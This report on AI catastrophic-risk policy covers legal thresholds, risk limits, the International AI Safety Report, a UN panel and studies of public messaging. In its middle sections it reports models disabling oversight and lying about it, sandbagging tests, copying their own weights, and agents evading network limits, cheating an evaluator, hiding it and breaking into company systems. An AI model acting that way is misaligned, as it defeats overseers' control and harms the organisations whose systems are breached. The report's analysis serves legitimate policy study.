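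OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar filter. It reserves its strictest tracking for dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow harm can qualify only if nobody could fix it afterwards, which would be very hard to show in advance for something like lost trust in institutions.

### Why a single incident is convenient

A regulator needs to know when a reporting deadline starts to run. California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Investigators can examine the records of one attack, and a court can judge whether the model contributed to it, but if the national suicide rate rises over ten years, AI may be one cause among dozens. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a company's right to argue that someone else was responsible, which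 would be much easier to argue about a long-term trend.

A definition built around incidents also gives companies something they can test. They can check whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, but there is no comparable test of whether it will weaken democracy by 2040. Without some limit on what counts as a catastrophe, a company might be held responsible for almost anything that goes wrong in a country where people use its products.

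This argument is strong for the reporting rules but weaker for the planning rules. SB 53 fines companies up to $1 million for failing to publish or report what they should, making misleading statements, or not following their own frameworks, rather than for causing deaths. A government can require a company to study a future danger without proving who caused a past death. Governments also regulate air pollution by limiting its average level over a year, without tracing individual deaths to particular chimneys.

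The EU's definition shows that legislators can define the risk without requiring an incident, but companies and officials may disagree for years about what counts as a "significant impact". A legislature could also keep a numerical threshold and add a cumulative test, such as more than 50 deaths in a year from the same kind of failure. That would count deaths that happen one at a time, as long as the list of causes was also expanded. It still wouldn't cover lost influence, which can't be measured in deaths.

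The state laws partly fill the gap by adding a second, much lower threshold. Companies must report any "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control over a model that kills or injures even one person. If models that had escaped control caused all thousand incidents in the example, companies would have to report every one. From 2027, California must publish anonymized summaries of these reports each year, so an official could notice the pattern.

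If a thousand criminals had instead each killed 40 people with chemical weapons that a model helped them make, the duty to report would be less clear. Nobody would have lost control of the model or stolen it, so the companies would have to report only if 40 deaths counted as harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths.

### Thresholds that apply before anyone is hurt

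A threshold of 50 deaths describes the harm to prevent, but a company that waited for that many deaths before acting would be too late. Laws and company policies therefore set other thresholds for when precautions begin.

The easiest number to check is the amount of computation used to train a model. All three states' laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, counting any later training. If a company uses $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to build a model and another $3 \times 10^{25}$ to refine it, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the model is covered. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue.

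Before training starts, a company can predict how many operations it will take, but not how many people the model might harm. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk at $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure, but its regulators can also consider other evidence, such as how many people use the model.

Computation is a poor measure of danger, though. When California's governor vetoed the earlier bill, he warned that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones. Better training methods can also produce the same abilities with less computation. A fixed threshold will also cover many more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

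California's technology department must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting in 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency choose the computing threshold.

Capability thresholds are closer to the danger itself. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then had to put safeguards in place before releasing it. The EU code requires measurable levels of this kind, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and a safety margin in case tests underestimate what the model can do.

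One model might cross all three kinds of threshold in turn. A company trains it with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which brings it under the law. Tests then show that it can help a beginner make a nerve agent, so the company restricts access. If someone gets around the restriction and uses the model to kill 60 people, the model has crossed the harm threshold too.

Governments have largely left the middle step to the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but not to adopt any particular threshold. The EU code likewise lets each company propose and justify its own levels. So two companies could follow the same law, get the same test result, and reach different conclusions about whether their models were too dangerous.

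### How much risk is acceptable

None of these definitions includes a probability. The state laws cover a "foreseeable and material" risk of 51 casualties, but companies could disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance per year is material.

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because the limits directly address what people care about, which is the harm a capability makes more likely.

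Other industries have used limits like this for decades. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was more than one in 5,000 a year. California's threshold uses almost the same number of deaths but doesn't include a frequency.

The main objection is that nobody can yet measure the risk from AI well enough to apply such a limit. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a weapon that could kill more than 50, and that a new model raises each person's chance of success by one in 100,000. The added risk is then about

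$$100 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \text{ a year}$$

or five times the British limit. But both inputs are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or ten times too low, the true figure could be anywhere from a twentieth of the limit to 500 times the limit. The same model would be acceptable at one end of that range and intolerable at the other. Engineers at a chemical plant can use decades of records on leaking valves and failed pumps, whereas an AI company has to estimate the behavior of terrorists using a tool that did not exist last year.

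Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this objection for now. They recommend that companies first choose a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. This seems sensible, because an uncertain estimate is a bad basis for a precise verdict, but writing it down lets outsiders see and challenge the assumptions behind the verdict. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also think governments have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

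*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by having a company convert its risk limit into pairs of measurable conditions, so that a certain test score would require safeguards of a certain measured strength. This makes daily decisions easier, but converting the limit still requires the same uncertain estimates.

The EU code handles the difficulty by letting companies choose how to express their estimates. They must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can use a percentage range or a word such as "moderate". They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable by criteria they wrote themselves. The code therefore requires companies to justify their decisions, but it doesn't ensure that they all mean the same thing by "moderate".

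### Red lines

Some researchers would rather set red lines, meaning things that no developer may build or allow, whatever the benefits. California's vetoed bill included a version of this, a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains no such ban.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed several international red lines at a meeting in Beijing. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others covered seeking power, assisting with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people had signed when it appeared in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

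Red lines do not require counting deaths, and they could prohibit a dangerous step years before it hurt anyone. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission would apply whether the danger was a sudden takeover or a slow loss of control. Such a ban is also easier to explain to the public than a risk limit of one in 5,000 a year.

But a ban also needs a test for whether it has been broken. If an AI system writes most of its successor's code and an engineer approves the work without understanding it, people could argue about whether the system has improved itself with human approval. The proposed ban on cyberattacks covered those causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", so anyone enforcing it would have to decide how large a loss is serious, as California did when it set its threshold at 1 billion dollars.

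## How the International AI Safety Report words an uncertain risk

California's legal definition of catastrophe includes a number of deaths but no probability. Governments still want to know how seriously to take the worst outcomes, so they asked for a scientific review at the British AI summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, followed by two short updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

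A team of more than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated advisers. The countries included China but not the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and about 30 civil society groups reviewed a draft. The writers had the final say over the content, but they do not recommend specific policies.

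Many of the report's contributors publicly disagree with one another. The writing group included Kasirzadeh, Davidson, Kapoor and two researchers who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, and Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers. None of them had to endorse every sentence, but a report with both Hinton and Narayanan as advisers will probably be cautious.

### Three conditions for losing control

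Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI agent that ignores its operator for an hour and then shuts down doesn't meet this definition. They say loss of control could happen only if AI systems can undermine human control, they tend to use that ability, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity.

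Most of the evidence is about what models can do, and nearly all of it comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower on tests when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to a new server. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and agents lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, though the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

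There is less evidence about tendencies. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you", which nobody had intended. In another case, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These examples show that training can produce behavior the designers didn't choose, but going to the wrong spot for a coin is very different from resisting shutdown. People might also direct an AI to escape control, out of malice or because they have grown attached to it.

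Bengio and colleagues rely mostly on reasoning when they discuss opportunity. They argue that an AI with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, and that competition may push companies to grant such access before they have good safeguards.

The International AI Safety Report attributes experts' disagreement about the overall risk to disagreements about AI's future abilities, tendencies and deployment. These differences compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose one expert gives the three conditions probabilities of 90, 50 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and another gives 30, 10 and 30 percent. Their overall estimates are then 22.5 percent and 0.9 percent, a 25-fold difference.

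Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be. They give no figures, so "some" could mean five experts in a hundred or ninety-five. Surveys of AI researchers try to supply the missing numbers.

The International AI Safety Report gives slow scenarios much less space. It acknowledges that loss-of-control scenarios differ in how quickly they unfold, but it discusses only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people lose control by relying on AI too much, and refers readers to a section on human autonomy. That section's main findings are about effects on individuals, such as weaker critical thinking and too much trust in AI output. A minister who read only the pages on loss of control could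 easily conclude that it happens only when AI systems actively undermine human control.

### What changed between the editions

The wording on loss of control changed in several ways between January 2025 and February 2026:

- The first edition described three camps of experts, who thought loss of control implausible, likely, or only modestly likely but severe enough to warrant attention. The second describes two, and neither simply calls it likely.
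- The first edition spoke of "no clear path" to regaining control. The second keeps that phrase in its summary but uses "extremely costly or impossible" in the main text.
- The second edition treats the place where people deploy an AI as a separate condition, alongside its abilities and tendencies.
- The second edition warns that models now more often recognize when they are in a test, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

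The second edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems.

The wording on likelihood therefore became slightly milder while the evidence became more worrying. The report may have merged the camps for brevity, but doing so hides the views of the most alarmed experts. Bengio was blunter at the launch, telling Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could not be "in total denial" about them.

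### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than researchers can collect evidence about its effects. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may happen before they act.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose precautions cost 5, the disaster would cost 100, and there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. A government that acts now pays 5. One that waits pays nothing if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, it pays 5 if proof arrives in time and 100 if it doesn't. With $q$ as the chance that proof arrives in time, the expected cost of waiting is

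$$0.1 \times [5q + 100(1 - q)]$$

If $q$ is 90 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 1.45, and waiting is better than acting now. If $q$ is 30 percent, the expected loss rises to 7.15, and acting now is better. The danger is equally likely in both cases, and only the chance of a timely warning differs. Two governments could therefore agree on p(doom) and still reasonably choose opposite policies if one expects a slow, visible decline and the other a sudden break.

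This calculation assumes that early precautions work. If they have only a 50 percent chance of preventing the disaster, acting now costs $5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 10$, and waiting is better even when $q$ is 30 percent. A government can also spend money to raise $q$, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents. That is a good investment in most versions of the problem, even if no one has settled how likely the catastrophe is.

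### What "likely" means to climate scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent, and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

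Bengio and colleagues often use the word "plausible", which has no set probability range. They write that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. At most one of these can happen, so the word covers quite different probabilities. When they report that some experts find human extinction plausible, a reader can't tell whether those experts mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

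Vague words make it easier for a committee to agree, as the CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered in 1951. His office had written that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Readers often misinterpret probability terms even when a report gives them fixed meanings. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the intended probabilities. Their estimates tended toward 50 percent, with "very likely" taken as less likely than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" as more likely. Many people made these errors even with the official definitions available. In a later study covering 24 countries, Budescu's team found the same pattern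 and showed that readers interpreted the terms more accurately when the numbers appeared in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although they assigned similar probabilities to the two phrases. Calling extinction "possible" rather than "unlikely" can therefore lead readers to a different decision, even if both words describe the same odds.

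The IPCC's likelihood scale would suit AI catastrophe badly. The two experts in the earlier example, with estimates of 22.5 and 0.9 percent, could both call loss of control "unlikely", but most people would not use that word for a more than one-in-five chance of losing control of civilization. The IPCC's confidence scale could also mislead readers. Evidence on loss of control is limited and experts disagree, so an author following the IPCC's method would probably report "low confidence", which many readers would take to mean a low probability.

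The IPCC has another approach for dangers it can't quantify well. In 2021 it reported that it could not rule out a sea level rise approaching two meters by 2100 under very high emissions, because scientists understand ice sheets too poorly. It had low confidence in this projection but still gave it to planners. The International AI Safety Report does roughly the same for loss of control. It could use numbers for narrower questions, such as the length of tasks agents will be able to complete by next year, and its second edition already includes forecasts of AI capabilities. Researchers can check such forecasts within a year or two, unlike a probability of extinction.

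### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Its 40 members aim for broad consensus and may not prescribe policy. Bengio also co-chairs this panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other members were senior advisers to the safety report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

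The panel's preliminary report, from July 2026, warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions. The second statement conveys very little about how likely disaster is, because it would be true whether the chance was one in two or one in a million. The panel also reports that agents have already disobeyed instructions, which is stronger evidence.

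The findings were presented less cautiously as they spread. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, presents science as what would be harmed. Unlike the panel, UN Secretary-General António Guterres could give governments advice. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch (UN News, 2026).

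In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described a real incident in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

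In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are the safety report's three conditions, and five months earlier most of the evidence for them had come from experiments. But people stopped the agents, so the incident was not a loss of control by the safety report's definition. Evidently, the conditions can hold to a degree that causes a serious break-in but nothing worse.

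The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the safety report does, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Its definition doesn't depend on whether they could eventually regain control, so it can include events that the safety report would exclude. An official who reads both documents could count the same break-in as loss of control under the panel's definition but not under the report's. The panel gives no probability or date for severe loss of control, and it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

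### Too cautious or too alarming

Climate science gives reason to suspect that consensus wording understates danger. In 2013 the historian Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they fear a reputation for alarmism. For example, the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections left out faster ice flow that scientists couldn't yet model. Soares's complaint about people who soften what they believe applies here too, though a committee may soften its text simply because its members disagree.

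The safety report also goes out of date quickly. Its second edition used evidence published before December 2025 and stated that agents "reliably fail" on longer tasks. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expected that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the trend continued. An annual review of such a fast-moving field will usually describe systems weaker than the ones in use. This is a good reason to update the report often, but it doesn't show that the chance of extinction is higher than the report implies.

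Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make the opposite complaint about the September brief. The brief says that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others find it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues think this looks neutral but supports a contested story about catastrophe. They also object to the brief's wording, because it says that words such as "cheat" don't imply a humanlike mind but then describes agents that "willingly" risked their reward for the good of the group.

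In their view, OpenAI was guilty of corporate misbehavior because it gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and failed to secure the system. They say that calling the result misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. They want governments to rely on legal liability, which requires no view about extinction.

They are right that nobody needs a theory of catastrophe to hold a company responsible for a break-in. Their criticism of "some experts" and "others" is also fair, since the phrasing suggests an even split without evidence of one. But a careless company's model can also have learned to cheat, and a court's verdict on the carelessness wouldn't show engineers how to prevent the cheating. Liability also works only if the company can pay for the damage and a court can hear the case. Hugging Face could sue over a break-in, but courts might no longer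 function after an irreversible loss of control.

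## Experiments on which warnings persuade people

Few voters will read an official report on AI risk, so campaigners have begun testing shorter messages. In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, who want the public to press for AI regulation, tested which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. For their study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

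The 1,063 American respondents each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by the number of times it was shown. A message shown 300 times, with 120 "most" picks and 45 "least" picks, would score $(120 - 45)/300 = 0.25$. Because respondents have to pick a least compelling message in every question, some message has to come last even if people find all 18 persuasive.

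Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about existential risk ranked last. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied the least. The ranking shows what people choose when they have to choose, but it doesn't establish that warnings of extinction fail, because there was no comparison group that saw no messages. When pollsters let people rate goals separately, the gap can disappear. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers.

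The detailed results are also less discouraging for people who warn of catastrophe. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had three messages, so one or two weak ones could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that theme mattered more than style.

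Warnings about jobs were the most persuasive. People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely saw the danger as a political issue and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. The first, based on terror management theory, is that people avoid thinking about death. The theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Someone who hears that everyone will die may therefore dismiss the warning, even after it catches their attention.

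The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow by a factor of $2^{60/7}$, or about 380, in five years. Someone who assumes that every seven months adds the same amount as the first seven would expect less than a tenfold increase. She may find a scenario like *AI 2027* absurd even if she accepts its starting point.

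The third is that most people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover, whereas a parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves.

The survey measured which messages people picked but tested none of these mechanisms, which Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge they inferred from research on other subjects. The first barrier fits their results poorly, since weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and focus group participants who discussed children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. It also fits poorly with the Harvard audience, where none of the newcomers whom Kestin and Soares surveyed lowered their estimate of the danger, though people who avoid thinking about death probably wouldn't have attended.

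The third barrier may be easier to overcome than it looks. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described parents asking whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. These parents saw extinction as a threat to their own families, a connection that a message test can't detect if it puts "children" and "existential risk" in separate categories.

Another possible explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely or that other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities found that these were the most common reasons among people who rejected the 2023 statement. A proper test would randomly assign people to groups and show each group a version of the same warning, with only one difference between versions. For example, one version could mention death and another only a permanent loss of control, or one could work out the doublings and another leave them to the reader.

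### Company chiefs and a real break-in

The polling firm Engagious tried a longer message that began with familiar problems and led up to catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants record how they feel about each part of a message by turning a dial as they listen.

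The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of that incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that the first groups had treated as conjecture now seemed plausible.

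The final script started with current problems, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children, and then described the break-in. After that, it covered future dangers, including people using AI to cause catastrophe and AI threatening humans by itself. It ended with six policies, including government testing, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

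This is a promising lead, but not an experiment. The groups were small, Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and its summary gives no group sizes or scores. Between rounds, the firm also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes, or a different set of people, could have contributed to the better reception.

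The groups were probably more useful for showing what people object to. Liberals liked the specific rules but doubted that anyone would enforce them. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but would grudgingly accept specific rules. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

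Polling fits the idea that industry warnings have reached liberals more than conservatives, though it can't show why. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent.

### When expert opinion lowers the estimate

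AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll, also found that appeals to authority did badly. Researchers asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. The main round had 500 participants. About 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the rest didn't change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

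The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. Participants were told that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own starting estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. A commenter suggested that they moved toward the experts' figure. If so, the argument persuaded people to worry less, the opposite of what its users intend. Speakers may want to find out whether their audience is already more worried than the experts before citing a survey of experts.

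Arguments about human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about dangerous new agents. This might interest anyone who prefers Christiano's whimper or gradual disempowerment to a hostile machine. However, only about 45 people saw each argument, so the difference between the share who moved up and the share who moved down has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way. Most of the ranking could be chance. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy about AI making music, and people rated it the third most compelling.

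Counterarguments had a larger effect. In an early round that listed them below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Later rounds left out the counterarguments, and estimates rose slightly overall. Anyone warning the public will face opponents, so tests that present only one side probably exaggerate how persuasive a message will be.

The question was also vague. One reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on LessWrong said he could imagine forms of "substantial" disempowerment that wouldn't be especially bad.

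### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran a more careful comparison for her dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the danger, the hopeful one stressed promising ways to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

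The fearful article raised readers' perception of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 percent rated the existential risk extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was two-thirds smaller. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which offset some of its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would approve AI systems much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The hopeful article increased it the most, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Support seemed to depend on fear and on whether people believed that regulation would work. The fearful article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause.

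The fearful and hopeful articles also slightly increased people's stated intention to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in ways other than emotion. Still, the study gives a reason to separate fear of a danger from confidence in a remedy, because a message can produce either one alone.

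### How much a single reading changes

Very short messages have little effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, had some people read one sentence about AI's dangers, including the possible end of humanity. Of these, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 59 percent of those who read a sentence about its benefits and 58 percent of those who read neither.

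Longer articles have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. They published the results in *Science Communication* in 2025. On scales from 1 to 7, the risk article made people rate AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas 0.80 points more negatively and lowered their support for developing AI by 0.67 points. It raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefit article made people more favorable to AI but didn't reduce their support for regulation.

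The risk article covered topics such as medical errors, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to warnings of extinction. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This removed some of the least attentive people from the groups that read articles but none from the control group, which had no article to read, so it could distort the comparison between them.

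Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used warnings of catastrophe mostly as a check in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes people's opinions. In the main experiment, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, described with or without human terms. The wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions.

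To check that a single session could change opinions, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible for harm, and on whether AI will replace human workers, barely changed.

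The strength of the evidence varied a lot by topic. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed opinions as if it hadn't. For safety testing the figure was 37, but everyone answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set after, so some of that change may come from the questions. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the topic most relevant to this report.

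The "Doomsday" readers also seemed to describe chatbots in more human terms afterwards, though the evidence for this was weak (a Bayes factor of 2.7). If the effect is real, warnings of catastrophe may encourage people to picture AI as a humanlike villain, which many AI researchers would like to avoid.

Much larger experiments have covered other subjects. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys with 7,867 Americans in total, and all the messages were about biased AI. In a much smaller pilot by Noah Wilson, 52 percent of people became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risk after a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56 percent became more supportive of federal regulation. These results still need to be compared with results from people who read something unrelated.

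### Belief, worry, support and action

These studies measure at least four outcomes: whether people believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, worry about it, support rules to prevent it, and do something about it. None of these outcomes guarantees the next. The table shows what each study found.

| Test | Belief in the risk | Worry | Support for rules | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of 18 messages | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Jobs and children seemed most likely to prompt it |
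| Focus groups on the break-in | Catastrophe became plausible | Many were horrified | Backed six policies | Not measured |
| Eleven arguments | Rose by 1.3 points on average | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fearful and hopeful articles | Fearful article raised it most | Fear drove much of the effect | All three articles raised it | Small rise in intentions |
| Benefit and risk articles | Risk article made views of AI's effects more negative | Not measured | Risk article raised it slightly | Not measured |
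| "Doomsday" packet | Darker view of AI's effect on society; loss of control unclear | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Support for rules doesn't always require belief in catastrophe. In its first round, Engagious found that people backed the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone may want AI companies to report accidents, for example, because she dislikes the companies. A campaign for incident reports may therefore gain little by first convincing everyone that AI could end humanity. People probably do need to believe in the danger to accept a long halt to AI development, because they would have to give up much more.

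None of the tests in the table measured actual letters, donations or votes. This matters because the amount of action depends on both how many people agree and what share of them act. Suppose 60 percent of 1,000 people support a law and 2 percent of those supporters write to their representative, producing 12 letters. A message that raises support to 66 percent would add about one letter, while a message that doubles the share of supporters who write, without changing anyone's mind, would add 12. Most of these experiments would detect only the first message's effect.

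In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) set out to measure behavior directly because earlier work had concentrated on attitudes. They studied persuasion by AI, though, not warnings about AI.

### Gradual against sudden

No published experiment appears to compare a warning of gradual AI catastrophe with a warning of a sudden one. A fairly easy way to do this would be to have two groups read stories with the same stated probability and the same ending, such as humans permanently losing control of their governments, but with the loss taking a week in one story and 40 years in the other. The endings would need to match because if one story ended in extinction and the other in disempowerment, researchers couldn't tell whether readers were reacting to the speed or to the deaths.

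*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tested a warning that resembles the gradual picture. Participants read about AI handling taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. One group also read that governments could become too dependent on AI and lose the ability to do the work themselves, but no group read about a sudden failure. The study measured participants' trust in government, sense of control, and willingness to hand such tasks to AI.

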